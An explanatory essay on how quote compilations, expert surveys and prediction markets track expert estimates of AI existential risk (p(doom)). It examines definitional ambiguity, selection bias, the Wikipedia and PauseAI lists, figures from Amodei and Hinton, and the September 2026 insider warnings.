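# Quote compilations, expert surveys and prediction markets as ways to track expert views on AI risk

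## What it means to track expert opinion on AI risk

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could end in disaster for all of humanity. Governments, journalists and investors want to know how many of them think so, how likely they consider it, and whether their views are changing. The estimates circulating in 2026 vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise between worried specialists and sceptical forecasters, in which the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 0.12%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question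 on the subject gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with individual answers ranging from 0% to 100%.

Part of that distance is real disagreement. Much of the rest arises because people are answering different questions or because someone chose to ask one group rather than another.

The figures come from three kinds of source. A quote compilation gathers public remarks or figures by named people; one example is *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign. In a survey, researchers ask many people the same question, either drawing a new sample each round or returning to the same panel. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets collect forecasts continuously. In a market, participants trade what *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) calls "shares in future outcomes", and observers can read the price as a probability.

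### The term p(doom)

p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The notation is the ordinary one of probability theory, where P(X) stands for the probability of X. The term started as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community with a strong interest in probability, in the late 2000s, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. The first use was probably a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, the community's main forum. Tyler was not raising an alarm. The comment asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and offered attention-seeking as one explanation.

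The term became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about the technology. It reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied in support that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the labs heard it as they would a risk estimate from an aircraft manufacturer.

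Some people inside the community want to retire the expression "p(doom)". In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists what speakers may mean by it: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person in all areas), or that we die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence. King counts about ten further meanings. *Taboo P(doom)* adds that the term can refer either to the probability that a bad outcome will happen or to the probability that it is already inevitable. Someone who believes the danger is large but that policy will probably avert it would give quite different numbers for the two.

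### What counts as doom

At least four outcomes travel under the one word, and they need separate names.

- **Extinction** is the death of everyone, or of so nearly everyone that recovery is out of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament drew the line at fewer than 5,000 people alive.
- **Permanent disempowerment** leaves people alive, possibly in large numbers and even in comfort, but without control over their future and with no way of getting it back.
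- **Catastrophe (10% threshold)** is an event that kills more than 10% of people alive within five years. It is terrible and, in principle, survivable.
- **Smaller harm events** cover everything below that line which somebody still calls catastrophic, such as a very destructive cyberattack.

"Existential catastrophe" covers more than one outcome on this list. The usual definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As *Extinction of the human species* summarises it, an existential risk is one that could either end intelligent life from Earth too early or permanently ruin most of what that life could have become. So extinction and permanent disempowerment both qualify, while a catastrophe at the 10% threshold qualifies only if humanity never recovers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers and rejects a simpler definition that equates existential catastrophe with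 human extinction. One of the objections is that humanity will end some day in any case, so extinction alone cannot be what makes an event an existential catastrophe.

The choice of outcome changes the numbers a great deal. In the tournament, which the institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 from all causes together and a 6% chance of extinction by the same date. For superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments, the medians were 9% and 1%. The median for extinction was therefore about a third of the median for catastrophe among domain experts and a ninth among superforecasters.

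A comment under King's essay shows how two people can misunderstand each other's p(doom) when they define doom differently. Alice says hers is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, meaning that AI kills everyone; he puts disempowerment at 95% but accepts it for the sake of progress. Their stated figures are 85 points apart, but their estimates of disempowerment differ by only five points, and Bob's is higher.

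Large surveys do not always remove the problem. The 1,321 researchers gave a single figure for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Quick polls on AGI doom* objects that nobody can split their answers into separate figures for extinction and disempowerment, and that respondents would disagree about whether a future in which AI rules and human welfare rises quickly is an existential catastrophe. Its poll therefore asks people to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom.

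Scribner reproduces a chart in which experts estimate a 21.5% chance of AI-related "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, and a 12.8% chance from false information. These estimates cover harms smaller than extinction, so comparing them with Hubinger's extinction figure would wrongly suggest that the experts in the chart are more worried than Hubinger.

Journalists also conflate different outcomes. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. The headline refers to extinction, but Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That is disempowerment, which may lead to extinction but is a different outcome.

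### By when, and caused by what

A probability without a date is hard to interpret. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, the adversarial collaboration used 2100, and the survey question quoted above has no end date. If someone gives 10% for the next ten years and the annual risk stays constant, the total by 2100 is about 54%. On the same assumption, 10% by 2100 means only about 1.4% for the coming decade. Few people think the risk is constant, but the arithmetic shows roughly how far apart two "10%" answers can be.

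In the collaboration, the median forecaster in the concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the median sceptic 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (88% and 90%). But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Forecasters can therefore disagree widely on one question and nearly agree on a related one, though the results do not show how much of the difference came from the longer horizon and how much from the wider set of outcomes.

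The phrase "by AI" needs the same care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has often given a range of 10% to 25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his full remark, which adds the risk of something going wrong with the model itself to the risk of something going wrong with "people, organizations, nation states". That total would include a war that governments fight with AI weapons, but an estimate of the chance that a system escapes control would not, so a list that shows both figures compares different risks. King reports that many people also use p(doom) for nuclear war and climate change.

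Forecasts can also be conditional. In a statement that Axios quoted in September 2026, Christiano expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers build it before alignment (the work of making systems pursue what their developers intend) is more robust. Someone who thinks disaster is 60% likely if that happens, and that there is a 30% chance of it happening, puts the overall chance of disaster by this route at 18%. A headline could report either the 60% or the 18% as that person's estimate.

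### Who is an expert

Existential risk from AI is not the established subject of any profession, so anyone who runs a survey or keeps a list has to decide who counts as an expert. The usual candidates are people who publish machine learning papers, AI safety specialists, staff at AI companies, economists and superforecasters.

Each group can claim expertise on part of the question. The collaboration traced the disagreement to expectations about how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every living person, and how well society will respond. Machine learning researchers know most about the pace of AI progress, and safety specialists have thought longest about dangerous goals. An economist who has studied how firms and governments adapt to new technology may be better placed than either to judge society's response.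 Company staff can see models before the public does, but they also have careers and shares at stake. After Hubinger's post, some commentators suspected fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Superforecasters have a measured record, though it covers questions that resolved within about two years.

Selection matters within each group too. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the domain experts who served as the collaboration's concerned participants. That movement has treated AI as a major danger for years. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This doesn't make the experts wrong, but it means that a figure like "experts say 20%" reflects who was selected as well as what the field believes. An early survey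 by Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, made its choice of experts visible by polling four separate groups in 2012 and 2013.

### Why an average moves

Suppose that a published average rises from one year to the next. The change has four possible parts:

*change in a reported average = change within persons + composition change + change of wording or definition + noise*

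Only the first is a change of mind. Composition change is movement that occurs because different people are counted.

The average of a list of expert estimates can change even when no expert changes their answer. Suppose ten experts give answers that average 5%. A year later, the list's editor adds five experts who all say 30%, and the original ten repeat their earlier answers. The average rises to (10 × 5 + 5 × 30) / 15, or 13.3%. A median is less affected in this case. If each of the original ten had said exactly 5%, the median would still be 5%, but it would jump to 30% if the newcomers outnumbered the original group.

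If some respondents answered the same question in both of two rounds, an analyst can use these matched respondents to separate changes of opinion exactly from changes in who responded. The total change equals the change in the matched respondents' average, plus the effect of newcomers, minus the effect of those who left. The newcomers' effect is their share of the second round times the difference between their average and the matched group's in that round. The leavers' effect is calculated the same way from the first round. In the example, the matched respondents' average does not change, and the newcomers are a third of the list and stand 25 points above the rest, which gives the 8.3 points. If the two rounds have no respondents in common, as in a repeated cross-section, the analyst has to assume that both samples represent the same population equally well. Nonresponse bias can make that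 assumption false in a way that can't be detected from the average.

Changing a question's wording can make opinions appear to shift even among matched respondents. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, researchers asked about extinction risk in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, and the estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among experts, many of whom already held considered views, but the size of the effect among them was unknown.

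Sampling is one source of noise. Answers to the 2023 researcher question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the mean of 1,321 answers has a standard error of about 0.6 points. With a random sample of 40 people, it would be about 3.6 points, and a rise from 12% to 16% might be due to chance. Another source is that respondents' answers vary from one occasion to the next. Kauk measured this in 241 large language models by asking each the researcher question five times. Only about half the variation in single answers (0.54) came from stable differences between models and their settings, and the rest came from variation between runs. Because people remember their last answer, they may be steadier than models or may only appear so.

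*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, identifies two more faults of expert surveys, anchoring and selection bias. It leaves open whether a sharp shift in survey forecasts of when AGI will arrive reflected a real change in experts' views or just noise. It suggests that surveying the same panel of experts repeatedly may help distinguish the two, because researchers can track how each person's answers change.

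### Measuring belief and estimating risk

A careful survey with a median answer of 5% can establish that the typical AI researcher in the sample puts the risk at 5%. It cannot establish that the risk is actually about 5%, however large the sample or good the response rate.

The Cosmos Institute contrasts estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, known as p(doom), with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but there are no such records for AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that there is also no standard method of calculation, and that each p(doom) is a personal judgement about timelines, technical difficulty and governance. Hinton, who had put his own estimate at 10% to 20%, told CNN in August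 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". A few of the speakers whose arguments appear in *Why They Disagree* (2025) go further and hold that assigning any probability to AI doom is invalid.

That last position is too strong. People act on rough judgements of unprecedented risks all the time, and putting numbers on those judgements at least lets others see how they differ. We can usually define a person's probability by the bets they would take, so that 10% means they would take a bet at nine to one. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* observes that this fails for the apocalypse, because the winnings would be worth nothing to the winner. There is also no record of past apocalypses against which to score a forecaster.

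Experts' beliefs about AI risk are worth measuring whether or not they are right. If the people building a technology think it may kill everyone, that is an important fact about them and their companies. But measuring beliefs and estimating the risk call for different study designs. Learning what machine learning researchers believe requires a representative sample of them, including those who find the question silly. To estimate the risk, one might prefer a small group with relevant knowledge or a good forecasting record, and give some members more weight than others. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) recommends wider use of the Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others. It also finds that writers on existential risk often cite figures from poorly executed methods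 when sounder estimates exist.

Agreement is easy to mistake for evidence about the risk itself. The median estimate from Kauk's language models was 10.0%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. But 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably echoing what people have published. Human experts read the same surveys. In the adversarial collaboration, when participants considered what would change their own estimates, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change theirs. If a hundred experts raise their estimates because ten respected colleagues did, a survey will record a hundred genuine changes of belief, even though only the ten colleagues may have had new evidence.

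## Published lists of p(doom) figures

Two easily found lists of p(doom) figures are the table in Wikipedia's article on the term and a page run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Their editors collect remarks that people have already made in public, rather than surveying anyone, and reduce each one to a percentage. The lists therefore depend on who happened to speak and how an editor interpreted the remark.

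### The Wikipedia table

By November 2026 the table in the article *P(doom)* had 39 names, with no stated criteria for inclusion. AI pioneers such as Hinton and Bengio appear alongside two technology journalists, a live streamer and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. A post on X or a YouTube interview can serve as the source, and four entries rely on interviews by the same host, Liron Shapira of *Doom Debates*. In March 2026 the table included an entry of −60% to −50% for Roko Mijic, who had posted "My P(doom) is negative 50%". A probability cannot be negative, and the entry no longer appears.

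Nine entries in the table have no date, and only five are based on remarks from 2026. At least one date is misleading. The table dates the 5–50% estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but he gave it in an online question-and-answer session in 2011. May 2025 is when a Wikipedia editor looked up the source. Definitions and time horizons appear only in footnotes, if at all. Four entries, including Hubinger's, give a time frame for the catastrophe.

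Editors usually replace an old figure when they find a newer or better source. The June 2025 version of the same article, *P(doom)*, shares 30 names with the November 2026 table, and the figures for seven of them differ by a percentage point or more.

| Person | June 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | >50% | >0% | >0% | An interview from 2025 replaced a remark from 2015 |
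| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 20% | New reading of the same 2023 interview |
| Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum | 10% | 12% | 12% | A 2025 interview replaced a 2023 post |
| Geoffrey Hinton | >50% | 10–20%, or >50% | 10–20%, or >50% | Fuller reading of the same 2024 session |
| Holden Karnofsky, formerly Open Philanthropy | 50% | 50% | 10–90% | An essay from 2022 replaced an article from 2024 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, AI writer | 60% | 70% | 70% | A 2025 interview replaced one from 2023 |
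| Elon Musk | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% | New reading of the same 2024 article |

The newer entry rests on a later remark only for Altman, Buterin and Mowshowitz. Even so, the fall in Altman's figure is an artefact of converting words into numbers. An editor based the old figure on his remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and the new one is based on "Big enough to take seriously". Bengio's 50% entry was a mistake. In the interview, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, and Bengio's own total was about 20%.

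Of the 30 people, only Buterin and Mowshowitz had given a comparable new number, and both had raised theirs. Yet the table's average for the 30 fell by 3.6 points in 17 months, taking ranges at their midpoints, ">50%" as 50, ">0%" as zero and the lower of Hinton's two current figures. Someone using the table to track expert opinion could mistake this fall for a drop in concern.

AI Impacts, the research project behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, avoids some of these problems by giving each estimate its own row, with the year, event and source. Its list has two rows from 2020 for the philosopher Toby Ord. One gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and the other gives a 20% chance that humanity fails to survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than us is created this century. The Wikipedia table gives a single figure for Ord,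 10%, dated 2023.

### PauseAI's list

PauseAI warns at the top of its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. Each percentage links to its source. The list mixes estimates from named people, including PauseAI's founder, with survey averages, one of them from 44 AI safety researchers in 2021, and comparisons such as Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumps. The page ends with an appeal to join the group, so its purpose is recruitment, even if every figure on it is accurate.

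PauseAI has also dropped details between versions of its list. An early version included a note that Buterin's figure "Specifically means AI takeover", but the current one does not. Hinton's entry once referred to the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next 20 years. PauseAI now writes that he "Recently said 'Kinda 50-50'" about good outcomes and had earlier mentioned 10%. That change moved Hinton from third-lowest on the list to above Bengio and Amodei, although an even chance of a good outcome is very different from an even chance of extinction. The page used to open with the lowest estimate, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and now opens with Yampolskiy.

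The lists also draw on each other. Yampolskiy's March 2024 post, "I am at 99.999999%", linked to the PauseAI page, and Wikipedia now cites the post. Scribner also links to the PauseAI page to support the point that the odds depend on whom you ask.

### Remarks turned into estimates

The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* places public figures on a verbal scale from "Very unlikely" to "Almost certain", with a quote for each and a label for how directly the quote answers the question. Of the 22 entries on extinction, four are labelled "Clearly Stated" and 14 are labelled "Editors Estimate".

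Altman's entry shows how editors can infer an estimate from a statement that contains no probability. In May 2023, Altman signed a one-sentence open letter from the Center for AI Safety, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The site's editors interpreted this as "Very unlikely". Because the stakes are so high, someone who put the risk at 1% could sign the letter as readily as someone who put it at 50%. Two years later, Wikipedia's editors listed Altman's estimate as above 50%, based on a different remark.

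The editors rated Hinton's statement that AI is "definitely a threat to humanity's existence" as "Little chance". They rated Bengio's statement one step higher, as "Unlikely", although he had written that even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe is unacceptable, which is a view about how much risk to tolerate. They put Christiano under "Little chance", while Wikipedia lists him at 50%. Both entries go back to the spring of 2023, but the editors' entry concerns an AI takeover in which many or most people die, while Wikipedia's concerns any irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of building powerful AI.

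The label "Editors Estimate" shows readers that a rating came from the editors, so they can discount it. Anyone who copies the ratings into a chart will probably leave the label out.

### Cherry-picking and recency bias

A list can mislead even if every entry is accurate. Suppose that 1,000 experts have an opinion and 100 of them hold a high figure. Suppose also that a low figure has a 1% chance of getting into print and a high one a 10% chance, because high figures make better news. On average, ten high figures and nine low ones will appear. The list is then 53% high, while the profession is 10% high. In general, if *q* is the true share of high figures and a high figure is *k* times as likely to appear, the share on the list is

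*kq / (kq + 1 − q)*

In the example, 25% of the figures on the list would be high if *k* = 3, and 77% would be high if *k* = 30. A reader sees only the resulting percentage and can't calculate *q* from it without knowing *k*.

The Wikipedia table allows a very rough guess at *k*. The median in the 2023 survey was 5%, so at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less. Only six of the table's 39 entries are plainly that low, or nine if we count two that give just ">0%" and one range of 0–10%. If the table and the survey drew on the same population, a person above 5% would have been at least three to six times as likely to get into the table as someone at or below 5%. They don't draw on the same population, so this guess is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

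Lists can overrepresent high estimates without anyone acting in bad faith, because a researcher who thinks the risk is 2% has little reason to post about it and a journalist has little reason to call. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) makes a related claim that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. Amodei runs an AI company, so he isn't a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible. Very low estimates can attract attention too. The investor Marc Andreessen's flat 0% and LeCun's comparison with an asteroid are as quotable as Yampolskiy's string of nines, so lists probably exaggerate both how high experts' estimates are and how much they differ.

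Recency bias also distorts these lists. The latest or most prominent remark replaces the earlier one, even when the two concern different events, as happened with Hinton on the PauseAI page. The lists leave out views that experts don't state publicly. An expert who has privately thought 3% since 2023 makes no news, and one whose estimate has fallen from 20% to 5% may never mention it.

### Dario Amodei's 25%

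Most of the versions of Amodei's figure in circulation come from two remarks. In the first, in October 2023, he said on a podcast that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" might be between 10% and 25%. The Blaze, following the *Daily Mail*, reported this as the chance of AI "destroying humanity", and its headline gave only the top of the range, one in four.

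The second came in September 2025, when an interviewer asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). He replied, "I really hate that term", and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Because the two add up to 100%, "badly", taken literally, must cover every future that isn't very good, from a botched economic transition to extinction. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) nevertheless defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. It also reported that Amodei had given 25% in the past, but he had given a range with 25% at the top.

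Other outlets interpreted the remark in different ways. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* described it in the headline as a chance of job losses and security risks, and near the end as a chance of "AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to include threats to "societal systems", existential risks and badly misused AI. On 9 September 2026 Scribner wrote of a 10%–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Another Axios article that day quoted Amodei's own words, but as proof that others had long "echoed" Hubinger's position on human extinction. Wikipedia's entry combines the 2023 range with the date and source of the 2025 remark.

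Amodei gave a range and later its upper end, and he described the outcome in different words each time. Someone who read only the retellings could easily conclude that he had moved from fearing serious trouble to predicting a one-in-four chance of extinction, but his original statements support much less than that. In January 2026, when his 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers drew wide attention, Fortune (2026) pointed out that he had been warning for years about bioweapons and AI escaping human control.

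### Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%

Hinton has given roughly the same figure for different events. In a June 2024 session with the AI evaluation organisation METR, he said his estimate was above 50% if he ignored everyone else's opinion, but 10–20% all things considered. By June 2025, according to a transcript from The Singju Post, he often put the chance that AI systems will "wipe us out" at 10–20%. In another interview, reported by Fortune, he gave 10–20% as the chance that they will "take over". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a discussion in which he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. He gave 10–20% again on CNN in August 2026, and on 9 September he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for human extinction.

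Takeover, catastrophic harm and extinction should not all have the same probability, unless Hinton thinks that each would lead to the others. A simpler explanation is that he doesn't mean his numbers to be precise enough to distinguish between them. In the August interview he attributed such estimates to "gut feeling", and he had described his own figures similarly in the interviews with other outlets.

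A p(doom) figure that is a gut feeling rounded to the nearest ten percent can stay the same when the person's beliefs change. According to CEO Interviews, Hinton has become more optimistic than he was a year or two earlier about designing AI systems that "care about us". This is weak evidence because it comes from a machine-compiled profile, but if it is right, his usual figure did not reflect the change.

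### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces his central claim, that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Coxon's post gave no probability, but Hubinger gave one of "more than 10%" within an hour and a half. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable systems, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Fortune called Coxon's warning the first about AI to go truly mainstream.

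News outlets published lists within two days. Scribner's appeared on 9 September and included older figures from Yampolskiy, Musk and Amodei alongside the new warnings. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) followed on 10 September with nine experts who, according to the headline, were warning that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. Zeteo drew heavily on replies that agreed with Coxon, so an employee who read the post and thought it overblown was unlikely to be listed.

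The view counts in Zeteo's article show how strongly attention can favor posts that give a number. Hubinger's post, which gave one, had 40.2 million views, while Wolfe's, which did not, had about half a million. Hubinger was also more senior and answered earlier, so the 80-fold difference can't be attributed to the number alone. Still, readers were far more likely to see Hubinger's figure than to learn that another insider had declined to give one.

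Retelling also changed the claims. In a public television interview carried by TPT, the presenter spoke of "a roughly 10 percent chance" that AI could end humanity and appeared to attribute it to Coxon. "More than" had become "roughly", and the ten-year limit was missing. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) discusses the word "could". Without it, Coxon's sentence becomes a forecast that humanity will die by 2030. Such a forecast would need separate arguments that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will kill everyone.

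### New belief or new willingness to speak

Much of the evidence suggests that people were publicly stating views they had held for some time. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and "express fear privately". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote in September that it had been "literally my day job to think about how to stop that". More than a year before, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. On 13 September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted Amodei's complaint that "For too long the industry lied" about the risks, which implies that the industry's public statements had differed from its beliefs.

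Researchers can become more willing to speak publicly about the risk without changing their beliefs. If 100 researchers had all privately put the risk at 15% for years, but each would say so only after a few colleagues had, one resignation could prompt most of them to speak within a day. The number of public warnings would surge, though none of their estimates had changed. Hubinger's entry in the Wikipedia table raises the same difficulty. The March 2026 version has no figure for him, so adding him changed who is on the list but doesn't show what he thought in 2024.

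Some people also seem to have changed their beliefs. Axios's reporters had been talking with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". The best-documented case is Christiano, who, according to Chivers, "now" saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His 2023 estimates covered the ten years after powerful AI arrives, whenever that might be. He could therefore have changed his mind only about how soon such systems will come, and not about how dangerous they are. To illustrate with invented numbers, if powerful AI quickly leads to a takeover in 20% of cases, and the chance that it arrives within five years rises from 25% to 75%, the five-year risk of takeover rises from 5% to 15%.

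The September statements can't show how much each of the two explanations accounts for, because most of the speakers had made no comparable earlier statement. A panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, could show this.

### What quotes are good for

Named quotes let readers compare a person's views over time. Christiano's 2026 statement could be compared with his 2023 views only because both were public and dated. An anonymous survey that draws a new sample each round can't show how an individual's views change.

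They also come with reasons, which outsiders can examine and dispute in a way they can't with a bare 10%. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which matters more than his percentage. According to a reporter's summary in the television interview, Coxon argued that competition between companies and the race with China prevent any firm from developing the technology safely, so the government has to get involved. If Anyone Builds It publishes experts' words at length, and its organisers have "concerns with the practice of trying to assign a 'p(doom)'".

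Finally, quotes can include people whom surveys tend to miss. A survey that samples people who have published papers may include very few of the employees who work with unreleased models. Axios argued that because of this access it "seems reckless not to take them seriously", but conceded that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Some of them have also acted on their views. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a post, though not of being right.

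Davila Montenegro suggests asking whether an insider is reporting an experiment, extrapolating a trend or stating a personal probability. Several of the September posts contain a fourth kind of statement, a claim about what colleagues believe. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Turner wrote of "many researchers". Such impressions may be quite inaccurate, because people tend to know colleagues who think as they do. But they are much easier to check than the risk itself. For example, an anonymous staff survey could test Marks's claim that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority.

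## Dated ledgers and signed statements

Editors added remarks to the lists in the previous section as they came across them, and often overwrote the old ones. A compiler can instead set a rule beforehand for which remarks to include and keep every entry with its date. Researchers did this for predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, years before lists of p(doom) figures became popular.

### The Armstrong and Sotala database

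Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, searched the literature systematically and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The dates bear on how much of the risk falls within the coming decade, but they are not estimates of the risk itself.

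The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and if a speaker gave a year with 50% confidence, he took that year. He recorded a collection of expert opinions as one entry with the median expert's date, so a survey of dozens of researchers could count as much as one journalist's guess. If someone predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligence, he did not adjust the date, because the list had about as many of each. He had to use judgement for phrases like "within thirty years", since thirty years might be the speaker's best guess or the far end of a range.

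Expert predictions were often fifty years apart. Even so, 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts added anything. They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time for it to save them. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the speaker's expected death.

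The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) points out that the published data had eight columns for how each person had arrived at the prediction, but none for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read one of the eight, "expert authority", as a list of experts. That column seems to mark experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which Grace could make only because they had published their data.

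Armstrong then supplied new figures for four groups:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do look different, so a change in the mix of people could mislead readers here too. Suppose such a database holds only the two kinds of researcher. If the proportion of AGI researchers grows from a quarter to three quarters, the share predicting AI in 10–25 years rises from 34% to 47% without anyone changing their mind.

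AGI researchers made 13 of the database's 41 statements since 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, and *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this kind of selection makes collected predictions too early by on the order of decades. People who expect AGI soon may also be more likely to state their predictions publicly. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* reports that far more people answer a survey when asked than volunteer a public prediction, and that the median survey date is later than the median public one by less than a decade. AI Impacts describes this comparison as rough and made little effort to control for other differences, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

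The database records when people made a prediction but not when they gave it up, which is a problem for anyone who wants to follow changes of mind. Armstrong included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He wrote in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stood by that date, yet the prediction still counted as one of the 95.

The other problem is choosing what to plot. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the database, reports that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. A chart of years remaining would therefore suggest stable opinion, while a chart of arrival dates would suggest that the same people were postponing AI by a year every year.

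### The AI Forecast Ledger

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website launched that year, goes further than the database and grades what people said. Its operators select "the loudest public predictions about AI" and give each one a target date and a written test. They link to the evidence and archive copies of it, and keep a dated history of changes to the entry. The operators decide the verdict, and two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check it blind.

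Five of the 11 forecasts had been settled by 4 September 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky had correctly bet against Paul Christiano that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four forecasts were wrong. Hinton had predicted the end of radiology, Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

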